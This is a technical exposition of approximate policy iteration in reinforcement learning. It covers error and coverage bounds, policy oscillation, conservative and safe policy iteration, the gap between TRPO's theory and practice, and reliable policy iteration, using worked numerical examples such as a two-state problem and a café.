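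The two-state problem shows why. Under "exit", the old policy, state 1 takes up a tenth of the discounted time. Choosing to stay in state 1 is a mistake of 0.17, which averages only 0.017 over the old policy's data. The true loss is 1.7, a hundred times as much. Repeating the mistake accounts for a factor of ten, since $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 10. Coverage accounts for the other factor of ten, because the new policy spends all its time in a state that made up a tenth of the data. If state 1 had made up a thousandth of the data, the average error would have been 0.00017 for the same loss.

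Scherrer and Geist (2014), in *Local Policy Search in a Convex Space and Conservative Policy Iteration*, give the long-run version in this form:

$$\text{average long-run loss} \le \frac{C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\delta.$$

Here $\delta$ is the average amount by which each round's new policy falls short of the truly greedy one, measured by one-step value over the states in the training data. The data follow some distribution $\nu$, and the loss is an average over the starting states of interest, which follow a distribution $\mu$. The coverage coefficient $C$ links the two:

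$$C = (1-\gamma)^2\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{i+j}\,\max_{\pi}\left\|\frac{\mu P_*^i P_\pi^j}{\nu}\right\|_\infty.$$

Each term involves an agent that starts from $\mu$, follows the best policy for $i$ steps, and then follows any policy $\pi$ for $j$ steps. The double bars denote the largest ratio, over all states, of the agent's probability of ending in a state to that state's probability in the training data. The maximum is taken over $\pi$, and $C$ is the discounted average of the resulting worst-case ratios. If $C$ were 1 and the shortfall were $2\gamma\varepsilon$ everywhere, the formula would reduce to Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis's bound.

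This requirement is demanding because it covers any policy at all. Scherrer and Geist describe a problem in which the first action leads to one of $N$ different states. For each state, some policy goes there with certainty. The training data must divide their weight among all $N$ states, so at least one state gets a share of $1/N$ or less, and the ratio there is at least $N$. With infinitely many actions, no choice of training data keeps $C$ finite. A language model has this structure from its first token, where $N$ is the size of its vocabulary.

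There are two ways to relax the requirement. One is to replace the largest ratio with an average of the squared ratio, as Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári do in *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration*, so a few badly covered states count for less if policies seldom reach them. The other is to change the algorithm. Conservative policy iteration, which moves only part of the way to the greedy policy, needs data that cover only the states the best policy visits, and some choice of data always does that. Nobody knows the best policy in advance, but Scherrer and Geist note that an expert in the problem may know roughly which states it visits.

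In Scherrer and Geist's experiments, the gradual method, which moved a tenth of the way to the greedy policy each round, gave smaller and less variable losses than moving all the way. They tested both methods on randomly generated decision problems of 18 kinds, with 50 to 200 states, and added noise to the values. They attribute the result to better coverage, but the methods also differed in step size, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of coverage from the benefit of smaller steps.

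### Policy oscillation

The alternation in the two-state problem is an example of policy oscillation, in which approximate policy iteration cycles among several policies. That example used hand-picked errors, but Bertsekas shows how cycles can arise without any noise when the value function has fewer parameters than there are states.

Each setting of the parameters gives every state an estimated value, and those estimates determine a greedy policy. The possible settings therefore divide into regions, one for each greedy policy. Evaluating a policy produces one setting, and the region containing it determines the next policy. If that region is the policy's own, the loop stops. With exact values the loop always stops eventually, but with approximate values there may be no policy where it can. It must then end up repeating a cycle, since there are finitely many policies and each one determines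 the next. Different starting policies can lead to different cycles, and only the long-run bound limits how bad the policies in a cycle can be.

Bertsekas reports that in the video game Tetris, methods based on approximate policy iteration averaged scores of a few thousand using a standard set of 22 features of the board. A random search over weights for the same features averaged between 600,000 and 900,000, so the features could represent much better policies than approximate policy iteration found. Bertsekas thinks the likely reason is oscillation between poor policies. A policy-gradient method and a method based on linear programming also scored only a few thousand with these features, so greedy updates may not be the whole explanation. He suspects that related difficulties affect those methods too.

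According to Metelli and colleagues, the policy typically improves rapidly over the first few rounds and then stalls or oscillates. They attribute the oscillation to how abruptly the greedy step changes the policy. In the two-state problem, a difference of 0.01 between two scores was enough to replace one action with another completely. *A reinterpretation of the policy oscillation phenomenon in approximate policy iteration* treats many greedy algorithms as a limiting case of policy-gradient methods, which use learned values to change the policy gradually.

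One way to prevent cycles is to restrict how the values are fitted. The main example in *Approximate Policy Iteration* (Bertsekas, 2010) is aggregation, which combines states into groups and solves the resulting smaller problem. If the weights of the states within each group stay fixed, the smaller problem stays the same from round to round and the loop converges. But aggregation can represent fewer value functions than other methods.

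### Values fitted only where the policy goes

Fixed weights are unusual in reinforcement learning because a learner normally fits its values to the states its current policy visits. Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, show how much trouble weights that change with the policy can cause in a problem with a single decision.

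From a starting state, the policy goes left through states B and D or right through C and E, and then the episode ends. Going right gives an undiscounted return of 2, compared with 0 for going left. The learner has a correct model of the problem but must give B and E the same estimated value, and likewise C and D. At the starting state, it compares its estimates for B and C.

Under a policy that goes left, the learner visits only B and D, and it can fit both exactly. That fit also determines its estimates for E and C, which it never visits. Young and Sutton built three versions of the problem that differ only in when the rewards arrive along each path.

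| True values of B and D | True values of C and E | Estimates for B and C after going left | Estimates for B and C after going right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 2 and 3 | 0 and 1 | 3 and 2 | Alternates for ever |
| 0 and −1 | 2 and −1 | 0 and −1 | −1 and 2 | Keeps whichever path it is on |
| 0 and −1 | 2 and 3 | 0 and −1 | 3 and 2 | Always ends up going left |

The last version is the most damaging. Even if the policy already goes right and the values of every state it visits are exact, one greedy step switches it to the worse path, because the unvisited state B is estimated to be worth 3. The loop then settles on the worst policy available. The average error over visited states is zero throughout, and the largest error is 3. An average-error bound doesn't help, because the policy that goes right never visits B, which makes the coverage ratio there infinite.

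Fixing the weights would stop the alternation in the first version, as Bertsekas's result suggests, but convergence doesn't guarantee a good policy. In the last version, weighting the states in each group equally would give estimates of 1.5 for B and 0.5 for C, and the policy would still go left.

Young and Sutton then tested whether practical algorithms have the same problem, using Q-learning, which learns action values directly, and two actor-critic methods, which train a policy and a value function side by side. In the last version, all three consistently ended on the worse path. Q-learning moved towards the better path at first, then suddenly got worse as its estimates became more accurate. In the alternating version, the actor-critic methods didn't oscillate, because they change probabilities gradually. They settled on a mixture of left and right at which the two estimates were about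 equal.

They also trained small neural networks to predict action values, with no forced sharing between states. A network with four hidden units learned good policies in all three versions, though very slowly in the last. With only two hidden units, 23 of the 30 runs in the last version settled on values that favoured the worse path, and the other seven oscillated. But in the version where the loop can get stuck on either path, every run with the smaller network eventually found the better one. Young and Sutton can't tell whether that reflects a general strength of the method or a quirk of their set-up.

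A method that estimates the gradient of the return from complete episodes, without a learned value function, avoids these failures. With suitably shrinking steps, it can't cycle, and the best policy it can represent is always a stationary point. But it needs more data because complete returns vary a lot between episodes, which is the main reason to learn values.

### How often does the worst case happen?

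These results arguably make approximate policy iteration look worse than it is. The bounds assume that errors have the most harmful signs in the most harmful places. In the chain problem, the errors must also shift by one state each round so that they always fall where the policy is weakest. Bertsekas writes that experiments indicate the long-run bound tends to be conservative, and that approximate policy iteration often gets within it after a few evaluations. He still calls the bound "far from reassuring" for problems with long horizons and large errors.

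Small errors often do no harm. A greedy step goes wrong only if the errors are large enough to reverse the order of two actions. In the two-state problem, when the policy already exits, exiting is worth 0.17 more than the alternative. Errors of size $\varepsilon$ can change that difference by at most $2\gamma\varepsilon$, so the policy stays optimal for any $\varepsilon$ below about 0.094. As the estimates get worse, the return holds steady until the errors cross that threshold, and then it can fall by 1.7 at once. More accurate estimates are valuable because they can keep the errors below the threshold, which is consistent with the success of the four-unit network in Young and Sutton's experiment. Young and Sutton doubt that larger networks will always be enough, since they expect future systems to face worlds far too big for any network to represent in full.

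Bertsekas's survey calls the idea that more accurate values lead to better policies "a reasonable but by no means self-evident hypothesis". The two-state problem provides a counterexample. The policy makes the right choice when both estimates are too high by 10, but the wrong one when they are off by only 0.1 in opposite directions. A developer who picked the more accurate estimates would therefore get the worse policy.

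The greedy step is also biased towards harmful errors, because it picks the action with the highest estimate, and overestimated actions are more likely to be picked. Suppose a state has one good action and 20 bad ones, and each bad action independently has a 5 per cent chance of an error large enough to put its estimate above the good action's. The chance that at least one bad action is ranked above the good one is 64 per cent. Problems with many actions are therefore at greater risk than the average error indicates.

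In *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case*, Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues (2025) consider the problem unresolved for the standard methods, which improve the fit of the values but don't change the greedy step. Their proposal, reliable policy iteration, changes the objective of the evaluation step, whereas conservative policy iteration limits how far the policy moves based on estimates that may be wrong.

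## How small must a step be to guarantee improvement?

The café assistant, who descales with the same probability whatever state the machine is in, earns more than the old policy when that probability is small and less when it is above 26 per cent. Calculating that threshold required complete knowledge of the café. Conservative policy iteration, which Kakade and Langford proposed in 2002, finds a safe step using only the old policy's data and the size of the largest reward, but the step is often tiny.

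### Mixing in a fraction of the greedy policy

Take an old policy $\pi$ and a target policy $\rho$ that is roughly greedy for the estimated values. Instead of switching to $\rho$, the method adopts a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a|s) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi(a|s) + \alpha\,\rho(a|s).$$

In effect, the agent flips a biased coin at every step, following $\rho$ with probability $\alpha$ and $\pi$ otherwise. The assistant's policies have this form. The old policy always sells, the target always descales, and $p$ plays the role of $\alpha$.

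Let $g(s)$ be the target's average advantage in state $s$, and let $\mathbb{A}$ be the average of $g$ over the states the old policy visits. The target can be worse than the old policy in some states, as long as $\mathbb{A}$ is positive.

In any state the mixture's average advantage is $\alpha g(s)$, because the old policy's own average advantage is zero. By the performance difference lemma, the gain is the discounted sum of $\alpha g(s)$ over the states that the *mixture* visits, and the data come from the old policy. But until the coin first comes up for the target, the mixture behaves exactly like the old policy and reaches the same states with the same probabilities. At time $t$ this is still so with probability $(1-\alpha)^t$. Otherwise the agent could be anywhere, and $g$ there can fall short of its average over the old policy's states by at most $2g_{\max}$, where $g_{\max}$ is the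 largest size of $g$ in any state. So

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) - J(\pi) \ge \alpha\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g(s_t)] - 2\big(1-(1-\alpha)^t\big)g_{\max}\Big).$$

Adding up the series gives

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) - J(\pi) \ge \frac{\alpha\,\mathbb{A}}{1-\gamma} - \frac{2\alpha^2\gamma\,g_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\big(1-\gamma(1-\alpha)\big)}.$$

The first term is the gain that the surrogate objective predicts, and the second is a penalty that grows as $\alpha^2$ when $\alpha$ is small. One factor of $\alpha$ arises because the target policy chooses only a fraction $\alpha$ of the actions. The other arises because the penalty also requires an earlier choice by the target to have taken the agent off the old policy's path.

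To turn the bound into a step size, Kakade and Langford multiply every return by $1-\gamma$, so that it becomes a weighted average of the rewards and lies between 0 and the maximum reward $R$. No advantage can then exceed $R$ in size. Replacing $g_{\max}$ by $R$ and simplifying the penalty leaves

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb{A} - \frac{2\alpha R}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

which is largest at

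$$\alpha = \frac{(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{A}}{4R}, \qquad\text{with a guaranteed gain of}\qquad \frac{\mathbb{A}^2}{8R}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, $R = 1$ and $\mathbb{A} = 0.1$, the safe step is 0.00025 and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125. The target policy chooses about one action in 4,000, so only about one in 40 runs of 100 steps would include any action it chose. If $\mathbb{A}$ stayed at 0.1, getting from the worst return to the best could take up to 800 rounds under this guarantee.

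Even a small step towards a better policy can make performance worse. Suppose a shopkeeper can spend £1 on stock that sells for £3 the next day, but the old policy never buys stock and throws away any it finds. The best policy buys and then sells. A mixture buys with probability $\alpha$ and then sells with probability $\alpha$, so its expected profit, ignoring discounting, is $3\alpha^2 - \alpha$ pounds, which is negative for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1/3. The method would reject this target, because buying has a negative advantage when the old policy then throws the stock away. *Multiple-Step Greedy Policies in Online and Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves more generally that, with exact values, mixing in the one-step greedy policy helps at any $\alpha$, but mixing in a policy that plans several steps ahead may not.

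### Sampling, stopping and the final policy

The step size depends on $\mathbb{A}$, which the algorithm has to estimate. Kakade and Langford assume that the agent can start from states drawn from a restart distribution $\mu$, which the designer chooses. The agent follows the old policy from there and stops at each step with probability $1-\gamma$, so the states where it stops follow the old policy's discounted shares of time. It then tries an action at random, goes back to the old policy and records the return. The algorithm multiplies each return by the number of actions and by the difference between the target's and the old policy's probability of the action tried. The average of these weighted returns is nearly $\mathbb{A}$. The number of runs needed grows with the square of the number of actions, which for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens is a factor of $10^{10}$.

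Suppose that whatever procedure supplies the target policies always gets within $\delta$ of the highest $\mathbb{A}$ available. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Find a target policy.
2. Estimate its $\mathbb{A}$ to within $\delta/3$.
3. If the estimate is below $2\delta/3$, stop and return the current policy.
4. Otherwise subtract $\delta/3$ from the estimate, to be safe, and use the result in the formula for $\alpha$.

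Whenever the algorithm continues, the true $\mathbb{A}$ is at least $\delta/3$, so the update gains at least $\delta^2/(72R)$. The return cannot exceed $R$, so there can be at most $72R^2/\delta^2$ rounds, or 7,200 for $\delta = 0.1$ and $R = 1$. When it stops, no policy has an average advantage of $2\delta$ or more. (All of this holds with high probability, since a run of unlucky samples can always mislead.)

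These results do not require accurate values in every state, unlike the one-step error bound for greedy updates. An average error of $\delta/2$ over the states that the old policy visits is enough to find suitable targets, provided each state's error is measured as the largest error among its actions.

The promise about the final policy depends on the restart distribution. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy, its lead over the final one, measured from the real starting states, is at most

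$$\frac{2\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_s \frac{d^{\pi^*}(s)}{\mu(s)}.$$

The ratio compares how often the best policy visits a state with how often the agent restarts there. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from the performance difference lemma. The other arises because the agent may spend as little as a fraction $1-\gamma$ of its discounted time in the states where it restarts.

With 50 states and uniform restarts, the ratio is at most 50. To guarantee a return within 0.1 of the best at $\gamma = 0.9$ and $R = 1$, $\delta$ must then be 0.00001, and the limit on the number of rounds rises to 720 billion. Kakade and Langford say that the algorithm stops in a "small" number of steps (the quotation marks are theirs). They care that the limit doesn't grow directly with the number of states, although it can grow indirectly, through the ratio.

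The guarantee covers only the average return from the restart distribution $\mu$, so the return from the real starting states can fall. Kakade and Langford say that in general no update can be sure to raise both, and they suggest including some real starting states in $\mu$.

### Larger safe steps

Kakade and Langford's step size allows for a target that disagrees with the old policy everywhere and has advantages as extreme as the rewards permit. In 2013 Pirotta and colleagues replaced these worst cases with measured quantities, in a method called safe policy iteration, and Metelli and colleagues later tightened the bound. Let $\bar D$ be the average total variation between target and old policy over the states that the old policy visits, and let $\Delta$ be the gap between the highest and lowest $g(s)$. The step and the guaranteed gain become

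$$\alpha = \frac{(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{A}}{2\gamma\bar D\Delta} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\mathbb{A}^2}{4\gamma\bar D\Delta},$$

with a full switch to the target if the formula for $\alpha$ gives more than 1.

In the café, $\Delta$ is £60, the gap between descaling's advantages of £14 and −£46. The rewards go up to £100. The gains below are in ordinary discounted pounds.

| Choice of step | Chance of descaling each day | Guaranteed gain | True gain |
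|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative, using only the maximum reward | 0.035% | £0.02 | £0.05 |
| Conservative, using the true $g_{\max}$ of £46 | 0.96% | £0.64 | £1.29 |
| Safe policy iteration | 1.3% | £0.91 | £1.72 |
| Best possible | 13% | – | £9.07 |

Under the most cautious rule, the assistant descales about once in eight years. Safe policy iteration takes a step 37 times as large, which is still only a tenth of the best step. The true gain is $140\alpha - 540\alpha^2$ pounds and the guaranteed gain is $140\alpha - 5400\alpha^2$, so the bound overstates the penalty tenfold. The bound covers cases where one unusual action changes every state from then on, but in the café a day's descaling affects only the next morning's machine.

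Metelli and colleagues compared the methods on a chain of 50 states, where the agent moves left or right, earns a reward in two of the states and slips in the wrong direction a tenth of the time. They used exact values, which leave no errors to guard against, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Ordinary policy iteration reached the best policy in one round, and safe policy iteration took 44. Conservative policy iteration reaches the best policy only in the limit, because its step shrinks as the remaining advantage shrinks. In safe policy iteration, $\bar D$ and $\Delta$ also shrink as the policy nears its target, so the step can grow to a full switch.

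They then estimated the values from samples on a four-state chain, using the number of samples the theory requires. These are the results at $\gamma = 0.5$ and the finest accuracy they tested, averaged over ten runs. Each total is the number of samples per round times the number of rounds.

| Method | Rounds | Final return (best: 1.80) | Samples in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative policy iteration | 262 | 1.59 | 507 million |
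| Safe, one step size for all states | 16.5 | 1.60 | 32 million |
| Safe, a step size for each state | 15 | 1.80 | 199 million |

Thirty million samples is a lot for a problem with four states. The methods with a single step size also stopped before reaching the best policy, presumably because the average advantage fell below the estimation error while the policy could still clearly improve in one state.

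Separate step sizes can also give a larger guaranteed gain. With one step size, the guaranteed gain depends on the square of the average improvement across states. In the method from *A Fast and Reliable Policy Improvement Algorithm* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and Wright, 2016), it depends on the average of the squared improvements. If half the states offer an improvement of 0.2 and the other half none, the square of the average is 0.01 and the average of the squares is 0.02. The method found an optimal policy on a similar 50-state chain in under ten rounds, but it requires rewards that don't depend on the action, and its bound guarantees no improvement if the starting policy is deterministic.

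Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues write that the recommended conservative step progresses very slowly in practice, and that people often need much larger steps, which have no guarantee. Metelli and colleagues' experiments support this. On the four-state chain with values fitted by a simple formula, ordinary policy iteration oscillated between two poor policies. Conservative policy iteration with a fixed step of 0.5 reached the best policy very quickly and without oscillating, but the theory gives no guarantee for a step that large, and the experimenters had to pick it from four candidates. In a grid world with 25 cells, even the safe methods ran without their guarantee, because the theoretical procedure would have compared about $10^{15}$ target policies and the experimenters therefore used far fewer samples than the proofs require.

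### From mixtures to trust regions

Mixtures of policies are hard to represent with neural networks. *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2013) describes the output of conservative policy iteration as a random mixture of every target policy found so far, so a thousand rounds could mean storing a thousand networks. They can't be merged by averaging their parameters, because that doesn't average their policies. Scherrer and Geist show that if a set of policies contains every mixture of its members, any local optimum in it has a performance guarantee relative to the global optimum, but they know of no useful way to parameterise such a set. They suspect that few people have used conservative policy iteration because it is complex to implement.

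*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman et al., 2015) extended the bound from mixtures to any new policy $\pi'$ by replacing $\alpha$ with a distance between policies. The proof uses a coupling, which samples the two policies' actions jointly so that they agree as often as possible. If the total variation distance between the policies in state $s$ is $D(s)$, they can choose the same action there with probability $1 - D(s)$.

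Run the two policies together from the same starting state. At time $t$ the chance that they part for the first time is at most the average of $D(s_t)$ over the old policy's states. After that, assume the worst, that they never visit the same state again. The steps after time $t$ make up a share $\gamma^{t+1}$ of discounted time. Adding up over $t$, the two policies' shares of time in each state differ, in total variation, by at most

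$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t+1}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[D(s_t)] = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\bar D.$$

Now let $g(s)$ be the new policy's own average advantage in $s$. The performance difference lemma averages $g$ over the new policy's states. Averaging it over the old policy's states instead changes the result by at most the share of time that has moved, multiplied by the spread $\Delta$ of $g$. Therefore

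$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) \ge \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}[g(s)] - \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\bar D\,\Delta\right).$$

Since $\Delta$ is at most $2g_{\max}$, this bound implies the version that Achiam and colleagues proved in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017). For a mixture, both $\bar D$ and $\Delta$ are proportional to $\alpha$, and the bound becomes the one that safe policy iteration is based on.

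The 2015 bound is looser, because it uses the largest distance in any state, $D_{\max}$. If no single action has an advantage larger than $A_{\max}$ in size, then $g$ lies between $-2D_{\max}A_{\max}$ and $2D_{\max}A_{\max}$. Its spread is at most $4D_{\max}A_{\max}$, so the penalty is at most

$$\frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,D_{\max}^2.$$

The square of total variation is no larger than the KL divergence, so the largest KL in any state can stand in for $D_{\max}^2$.

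Either version gives monotone improvement in average return if each round picks the policy that maximises the right-hand side. Leaving the policy unchanged makes both the surrogate and the penalty zero, so the maximum is at least zero, and the true gain is at least as large as that maximum. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) classes this as a minorisation–maximisation method, which increases a function by repeatedly maximising a lower bound on it.

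### What practical TRPO leaves out

At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $A_{\max} = 1$, the penalty in the 2015 bound is 39,600 times the squared distance. Even if an update could move probability in every state from an action with an advantage of −1 to one with an advantage of +1, the bound would be best served by moving only a quarter of one per cent of the probability. The practical algorithm, TRPO, departs from the theory in several places:

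- A cap on KL replaces the penalty. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced TRPO's simpler successor PPO, explains that no single penalty weight works well across problems, or even throughout one training run.
- The cap applies to the average KL over sampled states, although the 2015 theorem needs the maximum over all states. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) still makes this substitution for language models, averaging over a batch "for tractability".
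- The surrogate uses estimated advantages from a finite sample.
- The algorithm replaces the surrogate with a straight-line approximation and the KL with a quadratic one, and solves the resulting problem approximately.

Achiam and colleagues' bound goes some way to justify the average, since $\bar D$ is itself an average over the old policy's states. By Pinsker's inequality, a cap of $c$ on the average KL keeps $\bar D$ below $\sqrt{c/2}$. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) works out what follows for TRPO. The old policy satisfies the cap and has a surrogate gain of zero, so the policy that TRPO picks, if it solves its problem exactly, has a surrogate gain of at least zero. That leaves only the penalty, and in Achiam and colleagues' form

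$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) \ge -\frac{\sqrt{2c}\;\gamma\,g_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The right-hand side is negative, so the bound limits the loss but doesn't guarantee a gain. The penalised version subtracts the possible damage from the surrogate gain before choosing a policy, and keeps the current policy if no gain remains. The capped version takes the best surrogate gain inside the trust region, even when the possible damage is larger.

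The permitted loss depends heavily on the discount factor. With a cap of 0.01, rewards between 0 and 1, and a $g_{\max}$ of 0.1, a single update at $\gamma = 0.9$ could lose up to 1.3 from a return of at most 10. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the permitted loss is 140, which is more than the maximum return of 100, so the bound excludes nothing. Limiting each update also does little to limit the total loss over a long run, because a hundred small losses can add up. Undiscounted language-model training needs a different calculation. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026), for example, caps the distance summed over all the tokens of a response.

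### When the estimated advantage has the wrong sign

Small steps protect only against the new policy visiting different states from the old one, but they can't correct a wrong estimate of which action is better.

In the two-state problem, where staying costs 0.17 a day, errors of +0.1 and −0.1 made the greedy policy switch from exiting to staying, at a loss of 1.7. Suppose instead that the new policy stays with probability $\alpha = 0.1$. Then

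$$V(1) = 0.1\,\big(-0.17 + 0.9\,V(1)\big) = \frac{-0.017}{0.91} \approx -0.019.$$

The step is only ten times smaller, but the loss is about 90 times smaller because the agent now has to choose badly several days in a row to lose much. Still, any $\alpha$ above zero would give a loss. The trust-region argument fails here for the same reason. Staying has a positive *estimated* surrogate gain, so an optimiser that relies on the estimate will shift the policy toward staying rather than leave it unchanged.

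If the same errors recur every round and $\alpha$ stays at 0.1, the small fall in the true value of state 1 makes exiting look better again, and the policy moves back toward exiting until the mistake repeats. The return still falls in some rounds, but the loss never exceeds about 0.031. Full greedy steps do much worse, alternating between the best policy and the worst. With errors of +1 and −1, however, the wrong action, staying, looks better in every round, so small steps only delay the damage. After 50 steps with $\alpha = 0.1$, the value has fallen to −1.62.

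In this case, the sampling rule protects conservative policy iteration. Fresh returns would show that staying has an advantage of −0.017, averaged over the old policy's states, and the algorithm would stop. The samples must be accurate enough to distinguish −0.017 from a positive number, even though returns in this problem can be as low as −1.7. In their version for sampled data, Metelli and colleagues likewise subtract the largest possible estimation error from the estimated advantage and make no update if the result is not positive. Eshwar and colleagues instead guard against error by combining the conservative mixture with value estimates that never exceed the true values.

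## Can value estimates that never overstate restore the guarantee?

A greedy update can go wrong when it picks an action whose value is overestimated. Reliable policy iteration, which Eshwar and colleagues propose, keeps the greedy step but evaluates each policy so that the estimates never exceed the true values. The estimates then never fall from one round to the next, just as the true values never fall in exact policy iteration, but the policy's true return can still fall.

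### An inequality that rules out overestimates

The backup of an estimate $f$ in state $s$ is the expected reward for one step of the policy plus the discounted estimate for the state that follows:

$$(T_\pi f)(s) = r(s,\pi) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[f(s')].$$

True values equal their own backups. Reliable policy iteration asks for only half of that equation, the Bellman inequality $f(s) \le (T_\pi f)(s)$ in every state. Among the available functions that satisfy it and are nowhere below the previous round's estimate, the method picks the one farthest above that estimate. (Eshwar and colleagues use values for pairs of states and actions, but the argument is the same.)

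In the two-state problem, estimates of +0.1 for state 1 and −0.1 for state 2 made the greedy step switch from exiting to staying. Exiting gives zero reward and leads to state 2, so the backup of state 1 is $0.9 \times (-0.1) = -0.09$. The estimate of 0.1 violates the inequality, which allows at most −0.09 for state 1. At that limit, staying scores about −0.25 and exiting scores −0.09, so the policy keeps exiting.

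To see that no permitted estimate exceeds the true value, note that backups preserve order. If one function is nowhere below another, its backup is nowhere below the other's backup. Backing up both sides of $f \le T_\pi f$ again and again therefore gives

$$f \le T_\pi f \le T_\pi^2 f \le \dots \le T_\pi^n f.$$

The last term is $n$ steps of real rewards plus $\gamma^n$ times an estimate. As $n$ grows, the estimate's contribution goes to zero and the term approaches $V^\pi$, so $f \le V^\pi$ in every state.

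Now let $\pi'$ be the greedy policy for $f$. It has the highest backup of any policy, so

$$T_{\pi'} f \ge T_\pi f \ge f.$$

The old estimate $f$ therefore satisfies the inequality for the new policy too, so $V^{\pi'} \ge f$ by the argument above. It is also a permitted choice at the next evaluation, so the method always has an estimate to choose and never chooses one lower than $f$.

The first estimate must also satisfy the inequality. With discounting, subtracting a large enough constant from any estimate ensures this, because at $\gamma = 0.9$ lowering every estimate by 1 lowers the backups by only 0.9. Without discounting, that difference of 0.1 disappears. If a language model's responses score 0 or 1 at the end, an estimate of zero everywhere would satisfy the inequality.

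### A floor that rises while the return falls

Each estimate is a lower bound on the next policy's true value, and this bound never decreases between rounds. If the available functions include the exact values, the bound equals the current policy's values in every round, and the method reduces to ordinary policy iteration. Otherwise the bound is below the current policy's values, and the next policy's return can be lower than the current one's, though not lower than the bound.

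Suppose a network cannot give state 2, whose true value is 0, an estimate above −3. Under "exit", the estimate for state 1 is then at most $0.9 \times (-3) = -2.7$. Staying scores $-0.17 + 0.9 \times (-2.7) = -2.6$ and exiting scores −2.7, so the greedy policy stays. The true value of state 1 falls from 0 to −1.7. At the next evaluation its estimate rises from −2.7 to −1.7, so staying looks even better, and no later round reverses the mistake, though this does not contradict the theorem.

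The inequality also fails to fix the most damaging version of Young and Sutton's problem. In that version, states B and E had to share an estimate, as did C and D, and fitting only the visited states gave the unvisited B an estimate of 3, which made the policy go left. The Bellman inequality also applies to unvisited states. D gives a reward of −1 and ends the episode, so the estimate shared by C and D can be at most −1. B gives a reward of 1 and leads to D, so its estimate can be at most 0. This rules out the false 3, but B's estimate of 0 is still higher than C's −1, so the policy still goes left. The lower bound at the starting state rises from −1 to 0 while the return falls from 2 to 0.

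Eshwar and colleagues write that their method "fully restores the classical PI guarantees". That claim is fair for the value estimates but too strong for the policies, because they acknowledge in their appendix that intermediate policies may get worse.

Because the estimates rise and can't pass the best possible values, they converge. The greedy policy for the limit $f_\infty$ falls short of the best policy by at most

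$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\max_s\big[(T f_\infty)(s) - f_\infty(s)\big],$$

where $T$ is the backup that uses the best action in each state. In the example with the −3 limit, the bracket is 0.3 in state 2 and zero in state 1, so the bound is 3 against an actual shortfall of 1.7. Anyone who knows how the environment works can compute this bound from the final estimates, whereas the earlier bounds need a value error that is seldom known. Eshwar and colleagues also prove, under some conditions, that the limit satisfies the Bellman equation exactly for at least one state–action pair. In a problem with thousands of pairs, that is a weak property.

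The loop can also stop because no higher function in the available class satisfies the inequality. Eshwar and colleagues construct a case where staying put gives a reward of −1 a day, for a value of −10. Jumping gives −2 and leads to a state that gives −10 a day forever, for a value of −92. The function class has one adjustable number, $p$, which is the estimate for staying, and every other estimate is $2p + 15$. Fitting the value of the staying policy to that policy's own data gives $p = -10$. Jumping is then valued at −5, so the greedy policy jumps. Reliable policy iteration starts from $p = -57.5$, where the estimate for the state after the jump already equals its true value of −100. A higher $p$ would overstate that state's value and a lower one would reduce the floor, so nothing changes from then on.

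They describe such stagnation as a drawback of reliable estimates. It is harmless in their example because staying is the best policy, but with the −3 limit, the loop stagnates at the worst policy.

### What the conservative variant guarantees

Conservative reliable policy iteration evaluates policies in the same way but mixes in only a fraction $\alpha$ of the greedy policy. To choose $\alpha$, Eshwar and colleagues extend the performance difference lemma to estimates that satisfy the Bellman inequality. Let $\bar f$ be the estimated return of the old policy, averaged over the starting points. Let $\mathbb{A}_f$ be the greedy policy's average advantage according to $f$, $\Delta_f$ the spread of those advantages, and $\bar D$ the average total variation between the two policies. Then

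$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) \ge \bar f + \frac{\gamma\alpha\,\mathbb{A}_f}{1-\gamma} - \frac{\gamma^2\alpha^2\bar D\Delta_f}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \text{average of } (T_\pi f - f).$$

The averages at the end and in $\bar f$ are over starting points, and each starting point fixes both a state and a first action. The policies therefore differ only from the second step on, which is why there are extra factors of $\gamma$. The last term measures approximation error and is never negative. The best step for this bound is the one from safe policy iteration, with estimated advantages in place of true ones. A sharper version of the bound also uses the approximation error to adjust the step.

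The bound compares the new policy's true return with the old policy's *estimated* return. If the estimate is too low by $\varepsilon$ and the other terms add up to $G$, the new policy's true return is at least the old policy's true return minus $\varepsilon$ plus $G$. This guarantees an improvement only when $G$ exceeds $\varepsilon$. Eshwar and colleagues say they would have preferred a guarantee relative to the old policy's true return, but that return is known only approximately.

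With the −3 limit, this choice of step raises the probability of staying by one-eighteenth in the first round, provided some training episodes start by staying in state 1. The true value of state 1 falls by 0.01 instead of 1.7. But staying looks better in every later round too, so the probability rises by another eighteenth each time, and after 18 rounds the policy always stays.

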